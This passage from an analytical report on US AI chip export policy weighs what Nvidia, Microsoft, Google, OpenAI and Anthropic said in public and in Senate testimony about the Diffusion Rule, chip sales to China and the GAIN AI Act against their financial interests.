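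In April, Anthropic suggested that countries with strong data centre security could move up a tier. This could have given Poland much the same access as OpenAI's plan, but Poland would have had to prove its security first. OpenAI would have started Poland in the top tier and moved it down only if it failed to stop chip diversion.

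## Public statements and testimony on the Diffusion Rule and sales to China

Companies publish letters and articles to persuade, and they choose which objections to answer. Their public statements are therefore good evidence of what they wanted but poor evidence of why. Witnesses before Congress also want to persuade, but their testimony can be better evidence of a company's reasons if a senator asks about something the company would rather have left out.

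### The trade associations' letter of December 2024

The industry began campaigning against the Diffusion Rule before BIS published it. On 20 December 2024, five trade associations sent a letter, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), to President Biden's chief of staff and national security adviser, asking them to reconsider the plans described in reports. The five were SIIA, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and TechNet, a lobbying network of technology executives.

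All five companies had ties to at least one of these groups. OpenAI and Anthropic had joined TechNet by the autumn of 2024. TechNet's *Member Announcements* lists the newest members first, and both companies appear below a group that included the chipmaker TSMC. Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024) dates that group's arrival to 1 October. The evidence for Google dates from a few months later, so it was probably, but not certainly, a member in December.

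| Company | Signing association | Evidence of the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | TechNet | Joined before October 2024 |
| OpenAI | TechNet | Joined before October 2024 |
| Google | TechNet | Its chief legal officer sat on TechNet's executive council by April 2025 |
| Microsoft | ITI | Press reports of January 2025 describe it as a member |
| Nvidia | Semiconductor Industry Association | Its general counsel sat on the association's board in 2024 |

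None of this shows that the companies approved the letter. Anthropic belonged to a group that tried to stop the Diffusion Rule, and four months later it asked the government to keep and tighten it.

The associations predicted that strict country caps would push buyers in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East towards other suppliers, including companies linked to the Chinese state. They also doubted that BIS had the staff to run a worldwide licensing system.

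Another objection was that exporters would have to add up worldwide sales, including those of foreign competitors, to know whether a country had reached its cap. This would have been a serious problem if exporters had to do the counting, but under the final rule BIS counted only the chips it had licensed, so it could keep the total itself. TechNet repeated the objection in almost the same words in March 2025, two months after the rule was published.

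The associations also complained that BIS had classed the rule as "not economically significant", which exempted it from a fuller public process. They noted that the AI industry was worth many times the $200 million threshold, but the threshold applies to a rule's yearly effect on the economy, which the industry's size does not determine. The caps would have given them a stronger argument. At Anthropic's price for an H100, one country's cap was worth nearly $1.2 billion, so the rule would have passed the threshold if it blocked even a small share of planned sales worldwide.

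In January, ITI wrote to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and criticised the administration for insisting on publishing such a rule in its last days (BusinessWorld, *Tech group urges US to halt rule that would limit global access*). ITI wanted BIS to issue any new controls as a proposal first (Data Center Dynamics, *Tech trade bodies caution Biden against implementing AI chip gatekeeping rule*), but BIS did not. On the day the rule came out, a group of associations complained to Biden that BIS had consulted neither industry nor academics (NFTC, *Final Association Letter on Export Controls to POTUS*, 2025).

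TechNet was more conciliatory once Trump was in office. In its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), sent on 20 March, TechNet asked the new commerce secretary to improve the rule and listed parts worth keeping, such as sorting buyers by country and flexibility on small purchases. It wanted clear security standards in place of "arbitrary computing power thresholds", and agreements between governments that would let a country buy more chips. It also asked for more money for BIS.

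TechNet's position looks like a compromise among members who disagreed. OpenAI had just proposed security conditions in place of caps, while Anthropic had asked for agreements with foreign governments and more money for enforcement. Anthropic also wanted to lower the threshold below which no licence was needed, whereas TechNet counted that exemption among the rule's merits.

### Nvidia's statement of 13 January 2025

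Nvidia published its own objection the day BIS released the rule. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, argued that American leadership in computing had grown because the federal government wisely left companies free to design and sell mainstream computers. He said AI was now mainstream too, since it had become part of every new application, in fields from farming to education. In Nvidia's view, officials who controlled AI chips worldwide would be taking charge of an ordinary market.

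The argument depends on the word "mainstream", which can mean that many people use a technology or that the technology is not especially powerful. AI was in wide use by 2025, but few of the startups and universities that Finkle mentioned would have needed more chips than the no-licence threshold allowed. The rule most affected buyers building large data centres, whose purchases were not mainstream in the second sense.

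Finkle also objected that the rule would control technology already found in gaming PCs. The objection was partly valid, because Nvidia's fastest gaming card exceeded the threshold of 4,800 TPP. But BIS had created a lighter procedure for such cards in 2023, and the Diffusion Rule kept that procedure in updated form.

Finkle's complaint about secrecy was partly right. BIS had published no proposal, and the trade associations agreed that it had not properly consulted them. But the associations had known enough about the plan in December to write a detailed letter against it, and BIS gave companies 120 days to comment before they had to comply. Finkle also wrote that the rule had not had "proper legislative review", but Congress had already given BIS the power to issue export controls without proposing them first, so the rule did not need lawmakers' approval.

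The boldest claim, made by Nvidia, was that the rule would do nothing for American security. Nvidia offered no evidence for this, and it is hard to defend because BIS would at least have reviewed large orders from companies such as Megaspeed. Nvidia could reasonably have argued instead that this benefit was too small to justify the rule's drawbacks.

In the statement, Finkle warned that the United States would squander its technological advantage, but he did not make what became the industry's usual argument, that customers would buy from China. He also proposed no alternative to the rule. He praised the first Trump administration and looked forward to a return to its policies, in effect asking the new president to drop the rule.

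### What Microsoft wanted to keep

In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published on 27 February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the administration to simplify the Diffusion Rule and keep about half of it.

Smith wanted to keep what he called the qualitative provisions. These required operators to put advanced chips in certified, secure data centres, guard against diversion, and stop adversaries from using advanced AI services. He also asked for more resources for the Commerce Department so it could approve sales faster and enforce the rule better. He wanted to drop the quantity caps and the Tier 2 status of friendly countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

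These choices suited Microsoft. It could meet strict security standards more easily than a small cloud company could, and the caps were the part of the rule that limited its growth abroad. Still, security conditions deal directly with the danger that chips will leak from a data centre, while a cap only limits how many can leak. But BIS also meant the caps to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and its closest allies. Under Smith's version, a company could have built a very large and very secure cluster in the Gulf, and Smith did not say whether that would matter.

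Smith's main example was a $700 million expansion of Microsoft's data centres in Poland, which he had announced in Warsaw the week before. He wrote that American workers would benefit too, because a factory in Indiana was making the electrical generators. He also said Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States.

These figures suggest that the rule would have left Microsoft plenty of room to invest in Poland. Microsoft already planned to keep more than half of its spending in the United States, and the Polish project was less than 1 per cent of the year's total, well below the 7 per cent limit for a single Tier 2 country. Poland was therefore a weak example of the cap blocking an investment, although spending is only a rough guide to computing power and Microsoft would still have needed BIS to grant it universal validated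 status.

Smith's argument about customer confidence was stronger. A government or bank that moves its work to Microsoft's cloud expects to stay for years and to need more computing power each year, but in 2025 it could not know what the US government would allow in 2028. Even a cap that no one had reached could make such a customer hesitate, and Smith reported that customers in Tier 2 countries were already worried.

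He then argued that these customers would turn to China, which would make the rule "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector".

### Whether Huawei could have supplied the capped countries

Much of the industry made the same prediction. TechNet expected countries such as Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia to look for other suppliers or develop their own technology. Lisa Su, the chief executive of Nvidia's rival AMD, told senators in May 2025 that countries eager for AI would choose whatever was available. Michael Intrator, who runs the cloud company CoreWeave, thought they would accept something worse rather than go without.

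The caps never applied, so nobody can observe what the capped countries would have done, but one can check whether China had the chips to sell them.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. If all of them had been Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best chip, their combined computing power would have been about 2.5 billion TPP, or 158,000 H100s. That is about three times the ordinary cap for a single country. Divided equally among the 120 countries Smith counted in Tier 2, a year of Huawei's production would have given each the equivalent of about 1,300 H100s, fewer than one buyer could import from Nvidia without a licence.

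Kessler's figure was an estimate, and his department had reasons to present its controls as effective. But even if the true number of chips had been three times as high, they would have filled fewer than ten countries' caps, leaving none for China.

Chinese customers also wanted Huawei's chips. A month before the Senate hearing, Reuters had reported that Huawei was preparing mass shipments to customers in China, according to its later article *AI execs say US must increase exports, improve infrastructure to beat China*. Any chips Huawei exported would have left fewer for Chinese developers, who were already short of them. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 suggests that the shortage continued.

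The prediction was therefore wrong about what most capped countries could have done in 2025 or 2026. A weaker version is still plausible, because China's government could have sent a few thousand subsidised chips to a country it wanted to influence, and a small project like that can start a long relationship. Smith told the Senate that China was beginning to make such offers.

Smith supported the argument with the history of 5G mobile networks. In his written testimony, *Winning the AI Race* (Smith, 2025), he recalled that American and European companies had set the early standards for telecommunications equipment before Huawei overtook them with innovative and subsidised products. Countries that had built their networks on Huawei's equipment found it hard to remove.

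The comparison between AI chips and Huawei's network equipment holds for customers, who tend to stay with the first system they install, but not for production. Huawei could make as much network equipment as the world would buy, so the subsidies increased its market share. Subsidies also make AI chips cheaper for buyers, but they do not help a factory that cannot make enough chips.

Chinese AI models can spread without Chinese chips. TechNet conceded in its March letter that other countries would inevitably use Chinese AI and had already begun to.

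### The Senate hearing of May 2025

Smith repeated his case to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, a week before companies had to start complying with the rule. The other witnesses were Su, Intrator and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. By then the argument over the rule was nearly over, and the witnesses were in practice advising on its replacement. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by welcoming Trump's plan to rescind the rule, and the Commerce Department said the same day that a simpler one would follow, according to PBS News' *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing*.

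Cruz and the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, were sympathetic to them, having jointly urged the Biden administration not to adopt the rule. Cantwell wanted American chips to spread widely, with foreign governments promising to prevent diversion and admit American cloud companies. She also warned Trump against using export controls as leverage in trade talks.

Smith told the committee that the winner of the race with China would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted. He pointed out that 18 per cent of the world's people live in China, 4 per cent in the United States and 78 per cent elsewhere. These shares overstate the foreign market at stake, because buyers of AI chips are concentrated in rich countries and the rule left 18 of America's allies and partners uncapped. But they explain why Smith thought a policy aimed only at holding China back would miss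 most of the competition.

Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey asked what Congress could do to help. Smith gave the same answer as in February, according to the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He approved of the security controls that Commerce officials had drafted, but asked the government to "get rid of the quantitative caps". He said the caps had signaled to 120 nations that they could not count on the United States for technology they considered essential.

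OpenAI had assumed in its proposals to the White House that spreading American hardware and spreading American AI went together. Altman described AI as a stack, with chips at the bottom and applications such as ChatGPT at the top, and said he wanted the whole world to use the American stack. Kim then asked him whether a country that built on American infrastructure would be likely to use American applications. Altman replied that it probably made this "marginally more likely".

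That was a significant concession, because if American chips only slightly increase the chance that people will use American AI, selling more of them abroad does much less for American influence than the industry claimed. Altman quickly added other reasons for wanting the chips to be American. Nobody could be sure what a model trained on untrusted hardware would do, he said, and it might contain hidden back doors. He also expected companies to design chips, models and products together in future, which would make it harder to mix American and Chinese parts.

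The security argument applies to countries that would otherwise buy Chinese hardware, and few could have bought much of it. If the prediction about joint design proves correct, American chips will give American models a greater advantage than they did in 2025, when DeepSeek's models ran well on Nvidia's chips.

Altman also acknowledged an interest when he told another senator that the United States should aim to win with products as well as chips and models. He said he was "talking my book a little bit", an investor's phrase for giving advice that raises the value of what one owns.

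Su also had an interest, since AMD had just announced that it would lose $1.5 billion of revenue because of new limits on its sales to China. She asked for export rules that were simple to follow and enforce, and that gave allies "in the very broadest sense" access to American technology. When Cruz asked how far behind China was, she cautioned that a country can get a lot done without the best chips. Her answer could support either side, since it suggests both that controls achieve less than their supporters hope and that the chips China can still import are worth having.

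OpenAI had changed its position more than any other company at the hearing, though on regulation in general rather than on chips. In 2023, Altman had asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI models. In 2025, he told Cruz that a heavy-handed system of prior approval would be "disastrous", a change that Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, also noted. His testimony on chip exports matched what OpenAI had told the White House in March.

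### Huang's argument for selling to China

The witnesses had mostly discussed countries other than China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the United States should sell more to China as well. Two weeks after the hearing, he told reporters in Taipei that the export controls were a failure. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese companies the determination and government support to develop their own chips faster.

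He explained his reasoning more fully to investors later that month. He argued that China will have advanced AI whatever the United States does, because it has a large share of the world's AI researchers, and they need chips. In his view, researchers who use Nvidia's chips write software for Nvidia's platform and improve it for everyone. Without access to those chips, they will write for Huawei's platform instead, and Huawei will gain a protected home market and eventually use the profits to compete abroad.

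The fall in Nvidia's market share does not by itself show that the controls failed. They were meant to keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so its share was bound to fall, and half of a market that is short of chips may not be many chips. Huang's figure would be evidence of failure only if Chinese companies had used their new sales to close the gap in production or quality. Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output suggest that they had not done so by 2026.

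Huawei's main problem was access to the best chipmaking machines, not demand. A protected market raises a company's revenue, but Huawei could not spend that revenue on the machines because the United States and its allies restricted their export too. The effect Huang described would be much stronger if Washington had restricted only chips.

The argument about software is stronger. Chinese chips had poor software partly because few developers used them, and developers who have no alternative will fix the faults. Su described the same process from the American side at the Senate hearing, saying that more users bring more developers, who improve the technology and attract more users. Once Chinese developers have a platform that works, they may not return to Nvidia's even if the controls end. That would do lasting harm to Nvidia and some harm to the United States.

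It would also take years, so the strength of Huang's case, like that of Anthropic's, depends on how soon powerful AI arrives.

### Anthropic's reply

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, responded to the case for selling chips to China in testimony to a Senate foreign relations subcommittee on 2 December 2025. He had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House. At the time of the testimony, the government was considering whether to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Chhabra did not mention Nvidia or Huang by name.

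Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, argued that a country needs energy, talent and computing power to build the most advanced AI, and that China was seriously behind only in computing power. It was far ahead on energy. It had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and kept at least 80 per cent more capacity than it needed, compared with a margin of about 15 per cent on American regional grids. China also trained far more scientists and engineers. Access to chips and the tools to make them was therefore the most important factor that Washington could control.

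This is a better argument for restricting sales than the one Anthropic made in the spring. A new chip may have to wait for a power connection in the United States but could be used immediately in China, so selling it there might add more to Chinese AI than the same chip would have added to American AI.

Chhabra said the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that American designs were made in quantities perhaps a hundred times larger. The first figure is reasonable, since one processor in Nvidia's GB200 has a little over three times the TPP of Huawei's 910C. The second seems high. Together they would give American designs about 400 times the total computing power of Chinese ones. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 put Huawei at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, which makes Nvidia's lead somewhat more than 25-fold. The two comparisons cover slightly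 different years and companies, but that cannot explain most of the difference. A 25-fold lead is still large enough for Chhabra's purpose.

He praised the administration for refusing to let China buy Nvidia's newest generation of chips, Blackwell, and urged it to block H200-class chips "manufactured by any company" as well. He described H200-class chips as close to Blackwell in performance, but a Blackwell processor in the GB200 has about two and a half times the TPP of an H200. The H200's advantage over the chips China already had matters more. Its TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20 and about a quarter higher than that of Huawei's 910C, and Nvidia could make it in far greater numbers. Six days later, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China.

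Chhabra also disputed the idea that American sales could keep China dependent. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said in July that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Chhabra answered that the Chinese Communist Party would accept only other countries' addiction to Chinese technology. China's stated policy was to become independent of foreign supplies, so it would buy American chips only until it could replace them. On this view, sales would help Chinese AI companies through the shortage without slowing Huawei down.

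This weakens Huang's argument but does not defeat it. Beijing can want independence and still fail to persuade Chinese companies to switch, since they generally preferred Nvidia's chips when they could get them. Each year they kept using Nvidia's software would have made switching harder. Chhabra's stronger reply was that chipmaking equipment is the most durable source of American leverage. He asked for wider controls on it across China and matching controls from allies. With those in place, Chinese chipmakers would struggle to expand however much they earned at home.

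The two companies also focused on different periods. Chhabra told the senators that powerful AI would arrive during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, and Anthropic's 2026 paper on the subject concerned AI leadership in 2028. Huang was mainly worried about which platform the world's developers would use over the longer term.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in its own recommendations because Chinese developers compete with it. Chhabra accused them of copying American models through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. But Anthropic had also given up some revenue in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by companies based in China or another restricted country. Chhabra said that no other leading AI developer had done the same, and asked Congress and the administration to consider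 restrictions for the whole industry. The request was consistent with Anthropic's own policy, but it also served the company's commercial interest, since its competitors would have lost revenue too.

Chhabra also wanted the government to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy. Microsoft had opposed such a blanket ban in 2024. By 2025 Smith was asking the government to keep restrictions on adversaries' use of AI services. His position was still narrower than Chhabra's, since he told the Senate that the danger was the wrong users in China getting access for the wrong reasons.

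Anthropic's emphasis had changed since April, when it defended the Diffusion Rule's caps on how many chips a friendly country could buy. Chhabra neither mentioned the caps nor asked for a similar limit. In terms close to Altman's, he endorsed the Trump administration's aim of spreading American AI abroad, and asked that exports include American models and data centres as well as chips. He objected to filling Chinese companies' data centres outside China with American hardware.

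## Financial evidence of each company's interest

A company's accounts and contracts show what it stood to gain or lose from a chip rule, and therefore what it would have asked for if it had cared only about money. A request that matches does not prove that money was the reason, because a company can sincerely believe in a policy that is also profitable. A request that doesn't match is more informative, because the company must have had another reason or understood its interest differently.

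### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so its fiscal 2025 covers nearly the same months as calendar 2024. Nvidia (2025) counted Chinese revenue by the customer's billing address. Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026) counts it by the location of the customer's headquarters and recalculates the two previous years on the same basis.

| Fiscal year | China, by billing address | Share of revenue | China, by headquarters | Share of revenue |
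|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21 per cent | Not given | Not given |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17 per cent | $12.3 billion | 20 per cent |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13 per cent | $25.0 billion | 19 per cent |
| 2026 | Not given | Not given | $19.7 billion | 9 per cent |

The measures differ by $7.9 billion for fiscal 2025, presumably because Chinese companies had many purchases billed outside China. Some were likely billed in Singapore, which accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's billings that year but less than 2 per cent of its shipments. Neither measure shows where the chips ended up. For example, the measure based on headquarters counts sales to a computer maker such as Lenovo as Chinese even when the company builds the chips into machines for Europe.

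In February 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that sales in China had halved since the controls began, according to Fortune (2025). Sales in dollars had roughly tripled. Huang's claim makes sense only as a description of China's share of revenue, which fell by about two-fifths between fiscal 2023 and 2025, measured by billing location. The full decline since the controls began was probably larger, because they were already in force for more than three months of fiscal 2023.

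Much of that fall came from growth elsewhere, as Nvidia's American revenue rose more than sevenfold in the same two years. If Chinese revenue had grown as fast as Nvidia's total, it would have reached $28 billion in fiscal 2025, $11 billion more than it did. The $11 billion is a rough estimate of the revenue the controls cost Nvidia that year, and it assumes that Chinese demand would otherwise have kept pace with the company's overall growth.

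The cost of the H20 restriction is easier to establish. On 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip in China. Nvidia (2025) reported that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the restriction and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion more in H20 sales the following quarter, for a total loss of about $10.5 billion in less than four months. These figures support Anthropic's claim that Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion of H20s, because the sales Nvidia made and lost add up to about $15.1 billion.

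Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and for parts it had committed to buy. Adding this to the lost revenue would involve double counting, because much of the charge is the cost of making chips whose sale price is already included in the $10.5 billion. Nvidia recovered $180 million of the charge in the next quarter from inventory it had previously written down (Nvidia, 2025).

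Nvidia could afford these losses. It earned $18.8 billion in the quarter of the charge, and its revenue grew by 65 per cent in fiscal 2026 even though its Chinese revenue fell by a fifth. Nvidia could have gained much more from looser rules than it lost on the H20. Huang said in August 2025 that China could be worth $50 billion to Nvidia that year if the company could offer competitive products there (Fortune (2025)). That would have been nearly a quarter of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue, but Nvidia would have needed permission to sell better chips than the H20.

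US licences to sell chips to China earned Nvidia little. According to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for fiscal 2026, the government licensed some H20 sales in August 2025, and Nvidia earned about $60 million from them. In February 2026, the government licensed sales of small numbers of the more powerful H200. Nvidia had earned nothing from that licence by the time of the report and did not know whether China would let the chips in. In August 2026, Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter without assuming any from data centre processors in China.

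### What the Diffusion Rule threatened to cost Nvidia

The Diffusion Rule put much less of Nvidia's existing revenue at risk than the China controls did. Customers with headquarters outside the United States, Taiwan and China bought $4.4 billion of its products in fiscal 2025, or 3 per cent of its revenue, and some of those customers were in Tier 1 countries such as Japan and Germany.

That figure understates demand in Tier 2, because buyers there often get Nvidia's chips inside servers from Taiwanese or American manufacturers, or rent them from American cloud companies. For fiscal 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76 per cent of its data centre revenue from Taiwanese customers came from end customers in the United States and Europe. The remaining 24 per cent, from the rest of the world, was at most about $10 billion, less than 5 per cent of Nvidia's revenue.

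Nvidia's interest in Tier 2 was therefore mainly in future sales. In May 2025, it announced plans for large data centres in two Tier 2 countries, with the company Humain in Saudi Arabia and with OpenAI and the Emirati firm G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

Nvidia warned shareholders in its February 2025 annual report that operators with universal validated status "may choose to favor their own accelerators". Its public protest in January had not mentioned this risk. The most likely candidates for that status included Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which all design AI chips. Nvidia feared that the rule would steer foreign computing towards a few customers that were also becoming competitors.

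The warning shows that Nvidia had a commercial objection behind the campaign it presented as a defence of American leadership. Readers cannot tell from it how worried Nvidia was, because companies list many unlikely events among their risk factors, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Nvidia opposed limits on sales to both China and Tier 2 countries, as one would expect from its financial interest alone. The only puzzle is why it fought so hard to sell the H20 in China when it could sell nearly all its chips to customers elsewhere. In the short term, a lost Chinese order mostly freed manufacturing capacity for another buyer. Huang's argument about keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's platform would explain the effort, but that is also a commercial reason.

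### Microsoft's investments in Tier 2 countries

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, named six friendly countries that he said BIS had wrongly put in Tier 2, including the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft had agreed in April 2024 to invest $1.5 billion in G42, the country's leading AI company, and Smith had joined its board. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirates' national security chief.

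The stake was small for Microsoft, which had revenue of $282 billion in fiscal 2025, but its wider plans in the United Arab Emirates were large. In November 2025 the company said its spending there would total $15.2 billion from 2023 to 2029. It also disclosed that it had accumulated chips there equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s, and that the Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of another 60,400.

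Together those come to about 26,000 H100s, half of the Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap for one country. To stay within the 7 per cent limit for universal status, Microsoft would have needed the equivalent of about 370,000 H100s worldwide, which it probably had. Microsoft's Emirati plans for 2025, like the $700 million Polish project, would have fitted within the rule, so the company's interest was in being able to keep expanding.

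The rule's security standards would have cost Microsoft less than its smaller competitors. Azure already met the federal government's high-level standard for cloud services, which BIS made a condition of validated status. Much of the expense of vetting staff, auditing suppliers and reporting to BIS is also fixed. If it came to $50 million a year, a company with a million chips would pay $50 per chip, while one with 10,000 would pay $5,000.

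Microsoft had a commercial reason to ask the government to keep the security conditions and drop the caps, as Smith did. But it could have gained a larger advantage over rivals by asking BIS to raise the limits on approved operators and keep the country caps, because rivals without validated status would have had to share each country's cap of about 50,000 H100s. Smith instead asked the government to remove the country caps for everyone, perhaps on principle, or perhaps because Microsoft thought any cap on a country would frighten customers there.

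### Google's cloud regions and its own chips

Google had cloud regions, which are groups of data centres serving one area, in about a dozen Tier 2 countries. The regions included Warsaw, Zurich, Tel Aviv, Mumbai, Singapore, Doha and São Paulo. Google Cloud brought in $43 billion of its parent company's $350 billion revenue in 2024. Neither Google nor Microsoft publishes its computing power by country, so outsiders cannot calculate how close either was to the 7 per cent limit.

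Google also designs AI chips, called tensor processing units, and runs many of its own models on them. This made it less dependent on Nvidia, but BIS's controls still applied to its chips because they covered chips from any American designer. The version Google released in 2024 performs about 918 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 14,700. That is three times the control threshold and close to the TPP of an H100.

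Google's interest in the Diffusion Rule was mixed. The limits on foreign data centres and the requirement to keep half of its computing power in the United States would have restricted its growth. But universal status would have protected it from smaller rivals, and Google was the company best placed to fill its foreign data centres with its own chips, as Nvidia feared. A company with these interests would probably complain about its own burdens without asking BIS to open Tier 2 to everyone. Google's filing to the White House is consistent with these interests, but it was general enough to be consistent with several others.

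Google's silence on the H20 is harder to explain by its financial interests. Google had no AI chip business in China to protect, and its models competed with Chinese ones, so a restriction would probably have helped it. It may not have wanted a dispute with Nvidia, whose chips it rents to customers.

### OpenAI and Stargate UAE

In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres in the United States. Its partners included SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an investment company controlled by Abu Dhabi's royal family. OpenAI could not have paid for the project itself, because it reportedly lost about $5 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024.

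In May, OpenAI, G42 and Nvidia were among the companies that unveiled Stargate UAE, a cluster in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, of which the first 200 megawatts would open in 2026. At 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the server and cooling, the planned site compares with the Diffusion Rule's limits as follows:

| Site or limit | H100 chips, about |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cap for the Emirates, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
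| Cap with government assurances | 100,000 |
| First 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE | 143,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 320,000 |
| Full gigawatt | 714,000 |

The actual excess would have been larger, because newer chips do more computing per watt and BIS set its limits in computing power. An American operator with universal status would have needed more than 10 million H100s worldwide to put a full gigawatt of computing capacity in the Emirates, so Stargate UAE could not have gone ahead as planned under the Diffusion Rule as written.

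In March, two months before unveiling the project, OpenAI asked the White House to abolish the caps. It is unclear whether the company was already negotiating over the Abu Dhabi site, but it had Emirati investors and was looking for places to build.

One of OpenAI's proposed security conditions was that a company from a top-tier country should control each data centre. Under the plan for Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 would build the site, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The project would have failed that condition unless officials had put the Emirates in the top tier or counted operation as control.

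OpenAI and Anthropic both needed scarce chips and had Chinese competitors, yet they took opposite positions on the caps, so these shared interests cannot explain the difference. One explanation is that OpenAI planned to build abroad. Another is that Anthropic was more worried about where powerful AI would be built.

Those foreign plans also carried risks that BIS's security conditions did not cover. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) describes how Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States and Israel.

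### Anthropic as a buyer of scarce chips

Anthropic had little to lose from the Diffusion Rule in early 2025. It rented most of its computing power from Amazon and Google and had no large data centres of its own abroad. It stood to gain if the rule reduced competition for chips and slowed its Chinese rivals.

Anthropic's financial interest alone can therefore explain why it defended the caps and asked the government to restrict the H20, but not everything else it asked for. Buyers of fewer than 1,700 chips took too little of the supply to affect Anthropic much, so its request to lower the no-licence threshold makes more sense as a measure against smuggling. It also asked for controls on exporting model weights and stricter security for AI developers, which would have imposed costs on Anthropic itself.

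Anthropic also disagreed with a major investor about the Diffusion Rule. Google, which owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic by early 2025 and supplied much of its computing power, complained to the White House about the rule in March. Anthropic defended it in April.

The clearest financial sacrifice was Anthropic's September 2025 ban on customers with majority Chinese ownership. Anthropic estimated the lost revenue at hundreds of millions of dollars, when its annualized revenue was about $5 billion. But the ban also had some commercial benefit, because it made it harder for Chinese developers to train their models on Claude's answers.

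Anthropic's safety argument and its business interest are especially hard to separate. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, argued that a close race would push developers in both countries to release models before testing them properly. The company wanted democracies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That lead might give American developers time to be careful, and would also give Anthropic up to two years in which no Chinese company could match its products.

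The paper cites a finding by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This difference in safeguards supports the safety concern, but the finding cannot show how much the difference influenced Anthropic's position on chips.

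### Who backed the GAIN AI Act

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act of 2025 would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. A company seeking a licence to export such chips to a country of concern, such as China, would have had to certify that it had met American demand first, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill*.

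Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, led the effort to pass the GAIN AI Act, and supporters added its text to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* describes the Act as giving US buyers priority over foreign sales in general, while The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* describes priority only over sales to countries under an arms embargo.

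Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic backed the bill, and Nvidia opposed it. Google took no public position, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's position is not established.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) argued that startups and universities were waiting behind larger buyers for the best chips. It cited forecasts that limited capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, would hold back supply until 2028. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill would restrict even older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, urged Republican senators to drop the bill. Akin Gump reported that the administration thought the bill would undermine the strategy of selling American technology abroad.

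The bill helps separate security motives from commercial ones because it made chip exports depend on whether American buyers were still waiting for chips. A shortage in the United States doesn't change how dangerous a chip is in a Chinese military laboratory, so a company worried about security would regard the bill as a partial substitute for a ban. A company worried about its own supply would regard it as the right remedy.

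Microsoft's support for the bill fits its interest closely. As one of Nvidia's largest customers, it would have gained priority over Chinese buyers. investingLive (2025) reported that the bill's corporate backers also favoured a clause that would let "trusted entities" export chips without licences, which would have made it easier for Microsoft to equip its foreign data centres. Smith had warned in February that limits on exports to friendly countries would drive customers there to Chinese suppliers. That warning did not contradict Microsoft's support for the bill, whose export limits would not have hurt its business.

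Anthropic's support for the bill is weaker evidence of a financial motive, because both its business and its view of security gave it reason to want fewer chips in China. However, the bill's clause on trusted entities would have exempted large cloud companies from licensing, whereas in April Anthropic had asked BIS to keep a worldwide licence requirement. A strict advocate of controls would have disliked the exemption, but Anthropic's suppliers had good reason to want it. Anthropic may have accepted the clause to get a limit on sales to China.

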